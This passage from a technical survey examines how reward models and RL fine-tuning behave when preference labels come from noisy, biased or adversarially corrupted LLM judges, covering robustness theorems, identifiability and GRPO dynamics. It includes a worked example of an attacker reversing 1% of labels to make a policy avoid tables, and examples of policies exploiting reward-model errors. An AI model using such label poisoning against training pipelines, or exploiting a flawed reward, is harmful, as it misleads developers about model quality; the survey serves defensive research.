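The offset is zero for an uncorrupted label and can take any value within a fixed limit for each of the s corrupted labels. The learner estimates rewards and offsets together, with an ℓ1 penalty of λ|δ_i| on each offset, which sets many of the offsets to zero.

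In ordinary training, a label's influence on the reward model is near 0 if the model already agrees with it and near 1 if the model strongly disagrees. Their update formula implies that the offset caps this influence at λ. One absurd label can therefore do little damage, but if many labels are wrong in the same way, their effects still add up.

The theorem assumes a finite list of N prompt-response pairs, each with its own reward to estimate. With n labels, s of them outliers, the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the labelled comparisons, is at most of order (s + N)/n. This matches the rate for clean data if there are fewer outliers than rewards to estimate. The bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, for example from 100 outliers in 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a million. A judge with a constant error rate ε produces εn outliers, so the bound levels off at order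 ε, which allows a typical error of order √ε however many labels the judge supplies.

The theorem also does not show that the offsets help. It sets the penalty so high that the cap on each label's influence is 1, which has no effect, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary maximum likelihood. The evidence for the method comes from experiments on three simulated robots, where it outperformed standard training under every kind of noise that Bukharin and colleagues tried. These included a systematic error in which simulated annotators gave too much weight to the end of each clip.

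### An adversarial share of wrong labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes bounded corruption by an attacker who has seen the whole dataset and may change the responses as well as the labels. It also assumes that the uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

How much harm a small ε can do depends on coverage. Take 10,000 comparisons and an attacker who can reverse 1% of the labels. Responses with a table are truly better by 1, so 73% of clean labels favour the table in pairs that differ only in that respect. The attacker spends all 100 reversals on those pairs:

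| Pairs that differ in the table | Clean labels favouring the table | After 100 reversals | Estimated value of a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,655 (73%) | 3,555 (71%) | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 731 (73%) | 631 (63%) | 0.54 |
| 200 | 146 (73%) | 46 (23%) | −1.21 |

In the last row, 99% of the labels are intact, but a policy that maximizes the estimated reward never uses a table and loses 1 on every response that could have included one. An LLM judge biased against tables could cause the same damage without an attacker, because all its errors would fall on those 200 pairs.

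Mandal and colleagues propose a defence that begins with trimming. The learner fits the reward, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This requires a value for ε. The guarantee for the resulting policy depends on which of several coverage conditions holds.

Uniform coverage, the strongest condition, requires the compared responses to differ substantially in every feature direction. The theorem requires the coverage constant to be at least 5ε, which rules out cases like the last row of the table. The attacker's labels can then shift the estimated weights only by an amount roughly proportional to ε divided by the coverage constant. The policy's shortfall is of order ε^(1−o(1)), which is almost proportional to ε.

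A weaker condition concerns only the target policy, against which the learner's policy is compared. The target policy's responses may vary at most a fixed multiple, α, of the variation in the data in any feature direction. The estimated weights may then be far from the true ones in directions that the data hardly cover. The true weights are still guaranteed to fit the data almost as well as the estimated ones, with a gap in average log-likelihood of order ε. For small errors, this gap grows with the square of the error in reward differences, so the typical error over the labelled pairs is of order √ε. The condition on the target policy then gives a bound of order √(αε) on how far the learner's policy falls short of the target.

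The first algorithm for this case has an error of order ε^(1/4), which is worse than √ε. It uses an existing corruption-robust method to estimate how much reward a policy could earn under different weights. These estimates are off by about √ε, and calculating slopes from their differences increases the error to order ε^(1/4). A second algorithm obtains the slopes directly and brings the error back to order √ε, but it needs an additional limit on how poorly the data represent the target policy's average features.

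At ε = 1%, the three rates are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. Halving the bound requires reducing the number of corrupted labels to a half of its original value under the first rate, a quarter under √ε and a sixteenth under ε^(1/4).

The √ε bound describes how the damage scales, but its constants are too large to give a usable figure for a language model. The bound contains a factor of d^1.5. For single responses described by d = 4,096 features, the embedding size of Llama models that Im and Li cite, this factor is 262,144. Rewards in this set-up lie between −64 and 64, so no policy can fall short by more than 128. With all the other constants set to one, the bound drops below 128 only when fewer than about one label in four million is corrupted.

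Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend these results to several agents, each with its own reward and preference labels. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, and the error is the total that the agents could still gain by such changes. Under uniform coverage, this error is again almost proportional to ε. It is of order √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. Covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, because the learner must also know what each agent would gain by leaving it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so they also give a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, with the same √ε rate.

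Earlier lower bounds show that a rate proportional to ε is the best possible under uniform coverage, which Nika and colleagues consider rarely achievable in practice. They say it is an open question whether weaker coverage forces the slower √ε rate, which may instead reflect the available algorithms and proofs. They also know of no corruption-robust version of maximum likelihood for rewards outside the linear family, which leaves neural reward models without a guarantee of this kind. A true reward outside the assumed class would add further error. All these theorems fix ε for a given dataset, before the policy changes.

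### A test with a third of the labels flipped

Theorists usually test such results on small synthetic problems. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger test. Their theory concerns how much reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move only a limited distance K from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. It treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log m), and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The gain is therefore at most

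σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The same upper bound holds for noise-free labels and for Bradley-Terry noise. With suitably chosen comparisons, a policy can reach it up to a constant factor, which under Bradley-Terry noise depends on the noise level.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the "true" rewards and label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noise-free ones. The predicted curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 96% of the variation in the peak reward across values of M, compared with 99% without noise. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log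 M fitted the noisy results slightly but not significantly better. The predicted growth is slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% as M increases from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

These results do not show that reward learning tolerates a judge that is wrong a third of the time. Every flipped label came from the formula that the theory assumes, so flips were most common where the two responses had nearly equal rewards and a wrong label mattered little. The 70-billion-parameter model also both supplied the labels and measured the result, so any bias it had counted as part of the true reward.

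### Noise that varies between pairs

Several recent papers assume that the error probability depends on the pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They assume that the labeller is right with a probability that rises with the true reward difference and never falls below one half. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels also ranks nearly all pairs correctly by true reward. Agreement must exceed 85%, which is a demanding condition. If a quarter of the labels are randomly wrong, even the true ranking agrees with only 75% of them. Like Im and Li's uncertain pairs, the assumption excludes a labeller who prefers a certain style.

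Sun and colleagues also prove that neural reward models converge under plain Bradley-Terry noise if the true reward is a smooth function of known embeddings. This removes the restriction to linear rewards, but the bound can shrink very slowly. With 100 embedding dimensions, a smoothness of 2 and the paper's other regularity constant set to 1, the main factor in the bound shrinks as n^(−1/26), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about 67 million times as many comparisons.

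Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped. They predict this probability from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the difference between their implied rewards. Training alternates between updating this predictor and updating the policy. The method reverses a label when its predicted flip probability exceeds one half. They claim that the policy is consistent, meaning that it approaches the result of training on clean labels, if the flip probabilities are accurate.

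As in classification, the labels alone cannot determine these probabilities, so the choice of features has to. Xu and colleagues use features that ignore the order of the two responses, so their predictor receives the size of the length difference but not whether the better response is longer. A judge that favours length errs mainly when the better response is shorter, so these features cannot represent its bias.

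The optimal-transport method of Pan and colleagues discards scores that conflict with the scores of similar responses. Its error bound applies only to the retained responses, and the noise term in the bound is their average error probability times the largest possible loss. If the judge overrates a whole group of similar responses, their scores agree, so the filter does not remove them.

The same paper estimates label noise in public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a fitted model's confident predictions. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which people labelled, and only 6% in UltraFeedback, which an LLM labelled. A low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because if a judge always prefers long answers, a fitted model can learn that preference and Cleanlab then won't flag the resulting errors. These results are consistent with Lambert's description of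 AI labels as low in noise and high in bias.

### The guarantees side by side

| Result | Noise assumption | Function class | Coverage condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry noise only | Linear reward | Data represent the target policy | With pessimism, policy shortfall of order √(d/n) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Bradley-Terry plus random flips at a known rate ε < 1/2 | Log-linear policy | Starting policy varies in every feature direction | Policy shortfall of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) |
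| Im and Li | Random flips, or more errors on close pairs | Two fixed answers, clustered embeddings | New pairs from the training distribution | Exponentially small ranking error for ε up to nearly 1/2 |
| Bukharin and colleagues | s corrupted labels with bounded offsets | One reward for each of N prompt-response pairs | None; error measured on labelled pairs | Squared reward error of order (s + N)/n |
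| Mandal and colleagues, uniform | Any corruption of a share ε | Linear reward | Every feature direction | Policy shortfall almost proportional to ε |
| Mandal and colleagues, weaker coverage | Any corruption of a share ε | Linear reward | Target policy only | ε^(1/4), or √ε with a further condition on its average features |
| Nika and colleagues | Any corruption of a share ε | Linear reward for each agent | Every direction, or an equilibrium and single-agent deviations | Almost proportional to ε, or √ε |
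| Aouad and colleagues | None, or Bradley-Terry noise | Independent, normally distributed rewards | Comparisons chosen without knowledge of the rewards | Largest possible gain of order √(min{K, log M}) |
| Sun and colleagues, convergence | Bradley-Terry noise only | Neural network, smooth reward | New pairs from the training distribution | Reward differences converge, very slowly for large d |
| Sun and colleagues, ranking | Error rate depends only on the true reward difference | Any ranking model | New pairs from the training distribution | Nearly correct ranking if agreement with the labels is nearly complete |
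| Xu and colleagues | Flip probability depends on length, perplexity and reward margin | DPO policy or reward model | None stated | Consistency if the flip probabilities are accurate |
| Pan and colleagues | Error probability varies with the response | Reward model that changes gradually with the embedding | Retained responses only | True loss at most the training objective plus the remaining noise |

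## Realizability when the judge defines the labels

The theorems on reward models measure error against the reward that produced the labels. When an LLM judge produces the labels, that reward is the judge's, which may differ from the true reward. So even if realizability holds for the judge's reward, the learned reward can still be wrong. Realizability can also fail, because some judges make choices that no single reward explains.

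### Learning the wrong reward exactly

Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the score

s(y) = r(y) + b(y)

for a response y. Here r is the true reward and b is the judge's bias, such as a bonus for a confident tone.

1. The labels depend on r and b only through their sum, so they look exactly like the labels of an unbiased judge whose true reward is s.
2. A linear class with a feature for tone contains s whenever it contains r. A large enough neural network can also represent s. Realizability therefore holds for s.
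3. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues then applies with s in place of r, and the estimated reward differences converge to the differences in s.
4. The trained policy falls short of the best one by some small amount δ, measured in s.

The trained policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most δ plus the average bias of the trained policy's responses minus the average bias of the best policy's responses. More labels reduce δ but do not change the two bias terms, and training on s favours policies whose responses have a large bias.

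If a correct but hedged answer has a true reward of 1, a wrong but confident answer has a true reward of 0.5, and the judge adds 1 for confidence, the judge prefers the wrong answer 62% of the time. Collecting more labels on this pair makes the correct ranking less likely. Most labels favour the correct answer in about 13% of cases with 10 labels, and in fewer than 1% of cases with 100.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect for a single training step. If a learner uses N labels from a teacher model, the expected squared error of the gradient is B² + σ²/N. B is the distance between the average gradient under the teacher's labels and the average gradient under the correct ones, and σ² is the variance from one label to the next. Only the second term shrinks as N grows.

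They also trained reward models on mixtures of 5% human labels and 95% labels from smaller models, which disagreed with people mostly about verbosity and formatting. The human labels alone gave 66% accuracy. Adding labels from a smaller model that agreed with people 82% of the time raised accuracy to 71%, while adding labels from one that agreed 66% of the time lowered it to 64%.

### Why comparisons cannot separate truth from bias

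The designer cannot estimate r and b separately from the judge's labels alone, because for any candidate reward r′, the bias b′ = s − r′ gives the same sum and so the same distribution of labels. One such candidate is s itself, with no bias. Another is −r, which reverses every true preference and requires a bias of 2r + b. More labels from the same judge make the estimate of s more precise but do not help the designer choose among these candidates.

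Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward and, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, they determine reward differences only among items that they connect. If all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant in the reward. The policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, so a judge's bias matters only if it differs between those responses. For example, a judge that is equally lenient towards every response to a request for a poem about autumn does no damage.

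Assuming that the simplest explanation is correct does not resolve the remaining ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that has a perfect description of a person's behaviour and must split it into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. They show that every reward fits the behaviour under some planner. Among the simplest pairs that fit are a fully rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person did, and an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward. A pair that matches common judgements about human biases is likely to be more complex. Part of the argument is informal, because complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

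Likewise, the simplest explanation of a judge's labels is that the judge is unbiased, whatever its biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions it cannot deduce from observation. For a judge, one might assume that length is irrelevant to quality, or add labels from a source other than the judge, which a later section covers.

Richer reward models create more ambiguity of this kind. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a standard deviation as well as a mean reward, and shows that multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The source of disagreement is also ambiguous. If 60% of labels favour one response, every labeller may be choosing at random with those odds, or 60% of labellers may always prefer it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that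 anonymous binary comparisons determine the average preference but not how much of the disagreement comes from persistent differences between labellers. Repeated labels from the same labeller do determine that share. They are easy to collect from an LLM judge, but they measure its consistency and cannot rule out bias.

### Why independent flips keep the order

Independent flips leave the order of preferences intact, as constant error rates with a positive J do in classification. With flip probability ε, a preference probability P becomes

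ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

At ε = 30%, a preference of 90% falls to 66% and one of 62% to 55%. Both move towards 50%, and neither crosses it as long as ε is below 50%.

The flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a fitted reward may not still rank responses correctly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and an unrestricted reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that the labeller prefers a response to the others. Flipping each label with probability ε changes a Borda count of B to ε + (1 − 2ε)B. This increases with B when ε < 1/2, so the ranking stays the same.

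A biased judge has no such protection. In the example above, the bias lowered the probability of preferring the correct answer from 62% to 38%, making the wrong answer the more likely choice. The ranking theorem of Sun and colleagues rules out such a judge by assumption.

The guarantee for flips also has limits in practice. Frankel and colleagues found that simply pooling human and teacher labels worked much worse when they randomly flipped 20% of the teacher labels than when they flipped 5%. The theorem applies to a perfect fit to unlimited data, while they trained on a fixed budget.

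### Choices that no single reward fits

The discussion so far assumes that the judge has a consistent score, but some judges do not. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare three models' responses to the same instruction in pairs, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the three models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were similarly good. A preference for the first or second position explained only part of the effect. These judges are several years old, and current ones may be more consistent.

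Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and found no cycles among 20 models. A leaderboard can therefore look orderly even though the judge is inconsistent on the individual responses that a reward model has to score.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when the judge's preferences don't form a cycle. If a judge prefers a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the model requires it to prefer a to c 88% of the time. At any other rate, no reward fits all three preferences. If the preferences form a cycle, with each response beating the next 90% of the time, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared. With equal numbers of each pair, all three rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. If most of the comparisons are between a and b, a receives a clearly higher reward than b.

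Consistent judges can also produce inconsistent data when a designer pools their labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. In HH-RLHF, for example, annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. With LLM judges, hidden context arises if a designer combines several judges or changes the grading instructions partway through labeling.

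Suppose one set of instructions produces 60% of the labels and ranks three responses a, b, c. The other set produces 40% and ranks them b, c, a. Then a beats each of the others 60% of the time, while b beats a 40% of the time and c every time. The average win rate is 60% for a and 70% for b, so the fitted reward ranks b first, even though most labels prefer a to b. Without c in the data, it would rank a first. The order of two responses can thus depend on which other responses the policy generated.

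The Borda count also ignores how much a response matters in each context. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users slightly prefer not to see information about a grant for low-income students. The fitted reward is lower for responses that mention the grant, although the information matters a great deal to the students who need it. Least-squares regression on numerical utilities would converge to the average utility over contexts, which can favour mentioning the grant.

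### Using the wrong model of the labeller

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, have studied how much a wrong model of the labeller harms the inference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will realistically be free of errors, so it is important to know which errors each standard model tolerates.

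Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one negative and one positive result about how errors in a model of human choice affect the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The negative result is that when the possible actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a squared error in the reward parameters of more than half the largest possible value. The proof uses a case where the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

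The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with constant c. Roughly, raising an option's reward never makes it less likely to be chosen. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. In simulated gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors, even with a bias that Hong and colleagues derived from real human play.

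A mildly biased judge should therefore cause only a mild error in the reward, at least on average. But the theorem does not apply directly to comparisons. A single comparison is unaffected by the weight on any feature that both responses share, so with several features the concavity is strong only if the features are covered uniformly.

The kind of error also matters. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot watching a shopper who cannot assess the cheaper of two packages. If the robot assumes that the shopper could assess both, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot takes the worst possible feedback at face value and learns the opposite of the true reward. A similar problem arises if an LLM judge receives only the first part of a long answer and the designer assumes that its verdict covers the whole answer. In simulations,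 *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, so a judge's bias is much less of a problem when the designer knows about it.

### Clean labels and a restricted policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds another realizability assumption, because it represents the reward through the policy, and a policy with limited parameters can express only some rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when the policy can't express the reward behind the labels, DPO finds the closest reward it can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data.

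Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. DPO's implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, where β sets the penalty for leaving the starting policy.

1. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1.
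2. The implied rewards are then 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best response last.
3. With β = 10, θ is 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97.

If nearly all comparisons were between the second and third responses, θ would be −0.2 and the average reward would rise to 1.07. Neither dataset contains label errors, since all the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Training a separate, unrestricted reward model first avoids this failure, because optimizing on the true reward cannot make the policy worse than its starting point. With a biased judge, both problems can occur together, and DPO then approximates the wrong reward.

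### Low training error and high regret

The earlier example with tables showed that a small average error can hide a large error on rare responses. The resulting regret, which is the policy's shortfall in true reward, depends on how far training moves the policy towards those responses. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters but not the regret, because in some environments small errors in the reward lead to large regret.

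The following example shows the effect for a language model. One kind of response makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0.5, which the model predicts exactly. The mean absolute error is only 0.001. Training maximizes the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, which multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^(0.5/β):

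| β | Bad responses after training | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.435 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.022 |

A strong penalty contains the error, but it also limits what the policy can gain from the parts of the reward that are correct.

A small enough training error rules out high regret. If every response has a probability of at least p in the training data, a mean error of ε means that the error on any one response is at most ε/p. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then has a regret of at most 2ε/p. This guarantee is useless for text, because a response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and ε would have to be even smaller for the bound to rule out high regret.

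### When a student improves on its teacher

One theorem gives conditions under which a model trained on imperfect labels outperforms the source of those labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved it in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* while trying to explain why GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2. The theorem applies to regression, where a student model learns to predict numerical labels from a teacher. An LLM judge that assigns scores can be the teacher, and a reward model can be the student.

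The theorem assumes that the student's class contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. The student picks the function in the class with the lowest mean squared error on the teacher's labels. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the errors are mean squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared difference between student and teacher. The student improves on the teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the teacher's labels.

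The proof is geometric:

1. Treat each function as a point, with the mean squared difference as the squared distance between points. The student is the point of the class nearest to the teacher.
2. The truth is also in the class, and because the class is convex, so is the straight line from the student to the truth.
3. If the angle at the student between the truth and the teacher were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the teacher. That is impossible, because the student is already the nearest point.
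4. With an angle of at least 90 degrees, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the theorem.

If the student is a linear function of fixed features, with no limit on the weights, the inequality becomes an equality. The teacher's error then splits into a part the student's features can express and a part they cannot. Suppose these contribute 0.09 and 0.16 to the teacher's squared error of 0.25. The student reproduces only the first part, so its squared error is 0.09 and its misfit is 0.16.

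The student copies the errors it shares with the teacher. If a judge overrates long answers and the reward model's features include length, the reward model learns the same preference. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point out the limiting case in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. If the student's class contains the teacher's function, the student reproduces the teacher, and both misfit and gain are zero. The biased judge from the start of the section is an example of this case, because the reward model could fit its score s exactly.

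A more flexible reward model is more likely to be able to represent the true reward, as the theorem requires, but it is also more likely to be able to represent the judge's errors. Ideally, it could represent the true reward but not the errors. That is less likely if the reward model and the judge have similar representations, and Goel and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models overlap more. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that fewer dimensions of misleading group features pass from teacher (here, the judge) to student (the reward model) when the two are less similar, although the gain also depends on the make-up of the data.

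### Limits and extensions of the misfit theorem

A large misfit can accompany a loss in accuracy as well as a gain, so the designer cannot tell which occurred from the misfit alone. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a model with good representations taught one with poor representations, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. The same happened when they gave both models little pretraining data, because the smaller model then had the better representation. In both cases, the student could not express the truth.

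If the best function in the class has a squared error of ε, the bound gains a term of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. The effect of ε can be substantial. On a dataset of molecular properties, the student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit for all eight teachers tested, by 0.04 to 0.17. The teacher with the smallest error minus misfit still produced the best student, so this difference was useful for choosing between teachers, but calculating it requires true labels.

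Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to classification with the cross-entropy loss. The student has to minimize the KL divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary training. If its function class is not convex, it can average k functions, which adds an error term of order 1/√k. On four language datasets, larger students had more misfit with a GPT-2 teacher and lower test loss. But their gains were smaller than the misfit, and even students trained on true labels had a noticeable test loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the difference between gain and misfit to a failure of realizability. They left out HH-RLHF, the one preference dataset in the collection they drew on, because no model had seemed to do better than guessing on it in earlier experiments.

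These results describe the function that best fits the teacher's labels, but a neural network approaches that function gradually. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse this process for small image-recognition networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. When data are abundant, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. The student's agreement with the teacher may keep rising as this happens, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training.

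## Theorems on reinforcement learning with randomly wrong rewards

The theorems so far concern a reward fitted to existing labels. With pass-or-fail rewards, each verdict directly updates the policy, which then generates the next responses for the judge. The theory is simplest when the noise is independent, in which case the outcome depends mainly on Youden's index J.

### Why only J matters to the average update

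Take the judge from the classification section, which rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.5. Let r be the true reward of a response, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge gives correct responses an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. In general,

average reward = FP + J·r.

This is an affine function of the true reward, with slope J and offset FP. The formula holds for an individual response only if the judge accepts every wrong response with the same probability FP and every correct one with the same probability 1 − FN. The derivation needs independent noise to meet this condition.

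GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the group. If a share r̄ of the group is correct, the expected difference is

(FP + J·r) − (FP + J·r̄) = J·(r − r̄).

For a group of eight responses with two correct ones, a perfect judge gives +0.75 to each correct response and −0.25 to each wrong one. The example judge gives +0.375 and −0.125 on average, exactly half as much. The offset has disappeared, so a judge that accepts half of all wrong responses and every correct one would give the same averages. These averages hold whether or not the errors on the eight responses are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

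GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is s = √(m(1 − m)) when the judge accepts a share m of the responses. An accepted response has an advantage of (1 − m)/s and a rejected one −m/s, a difference of 1/s. The judge accepts correct responses at a rate J higher than wrong ones, so their average advantage is J/s higher. This step does assume that the verdict on a response is independent of the other verdicts in its group.

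El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, express both results as a scaling of the gradient. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, noise multiplies the average gradient for a prompt by J. In GRPO, noise multiplies it by J times the ratio of the noise-free standard deviation to the noisy one. If 20% of responses are correct, the example judge's noise raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.49, and the GRPO gradient shrinks to 41% of its noise-free size.

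### An equation for wrong responses

Rad and colleagues use the difference J/s to follow a single prompt through training. Here w is the probability that the policy answers the prompt wrongly, and t is time in training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

1. The policy controls w through its log-odds, log(w/(1 − w)).
2. The average update lowers the log-odds at the rate w(1 − w)·J/s. The factor w(1 − w) is small when nearly all responses are of one kind, because there is then little to compare.
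3. A small change in the log-odds changes w by w(1 − w) times as much.

Together these give

dw/dt = −(J/s) · w²(1 − w)², where m = 1 − FN − J·w.

Everything on the right except J is positive while w lies strictly between 0 and 1, so J alone decides the direction:

- If J > 0, w falls towards 0 and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- If J = 0, w has no tendency to rise or fall, although chance still moves it.
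- If J < 0, w rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

Rad and colleagues summarize the case J > 0 as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but does not change its end point. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The following table gives the times the equation implies for the example judge.

| Share of correct responses | Time with a perfect judge | Time with the example judge | Ratio |
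|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 6.0 | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| 80% to 99% | 16.7 | 83.7 | 5.0 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 43.5 | 725 | 16.7 |

The estimate fits the first row, but the delay grows as the policy becomes nearly perfect. With a perfect judge, nearly all rewards are then 1, so their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it amplifies the penalty on the few remaining mistakes. If the judge rejects 20% of correct responses, the standard deviation stays near 0.4 and this amplification never happens. In the long run, w shrinks as 1/t if the judge has any false negatives and as 1/t² if it has none.

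Whether false negatives or false positives slow learning more therefore depends on the stage of training. If one judge makes only false negatives and another only false positives, and both have J = 0.3, then under the equation learning is 2.3 times as fast with the first judge when 13% of responses are correct. The speeds are equal at 50%, and above that learning is faster with the second judge. Experimental results are mixed. In the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, training went better with the judge that made only false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful in mathematics, and also found an accuracy gap that persisted despite much more compute.

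Real prompts have multiple correct responses and multiple wrong ones. Rad and colleagues group the responses into modes, such as recurring solution methods, and find that the equation for w gains a factor equal to the sum of the squared shares of the modes among correct responses plus the same sum for wrong ones. Learning is ten times slower with ten equally common modes of each kind than with one of each. When J is positive, the most common correct mode gradually replaces the other correct ones, while the wrong modes become equally common. They assume that the judge accepts all wrong modes at one rate and all correct modes at another. If it accepted one wrong mode more often than the rest, w alone would no longer describe the state of training.

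### When the end point changes

The promise of a common end point has several conditions, most of which Rad and colleagues state themselves.

The policy must start with some chance of a correct response, because if w = 1 the equation gives no change, whatever J is. A tiny chance is enough in theory, but learning from it is very slow in practice. With a perfect judge, the policy takes about 20 units of time to go from 1% correct to 50%, and about 2,000 to reach 50% from one in a million.

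The equation is also a mean-field approximation, which follows the average update and ignores chance. It assumes small steps and fresh responses from the current policy. Under these assumptions, the clipping that GRPO applies to large changes has no effect on the equation to first order. But real groups are small, and their verdicts fluctuate. When 13% of responses are correct, the judge with J = 0.3 and only false negatives accepts just 3.9% of responses, so 73% of groups of eight contain no accepted response and produce no update. These fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population.

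A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, changes where training ends. Rad and colleagues add a term to the equation that pulls the log-odds of w back towards their starting value, and training settles where this pull balances that of the reward. If the policy initially answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and the penalty strength is 0.1 relative to the learning rate, accuracy settles at 87% with a perfect judge and 70% with the example judge. Longer training does not close this gap. When J < 0, the penalty instead prevents complete collapse.

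El Mansouri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model where each round of training solves the penalized problem exactly. The odds of a correct response after a round are then

starting odds × exp(J / (β·s)),

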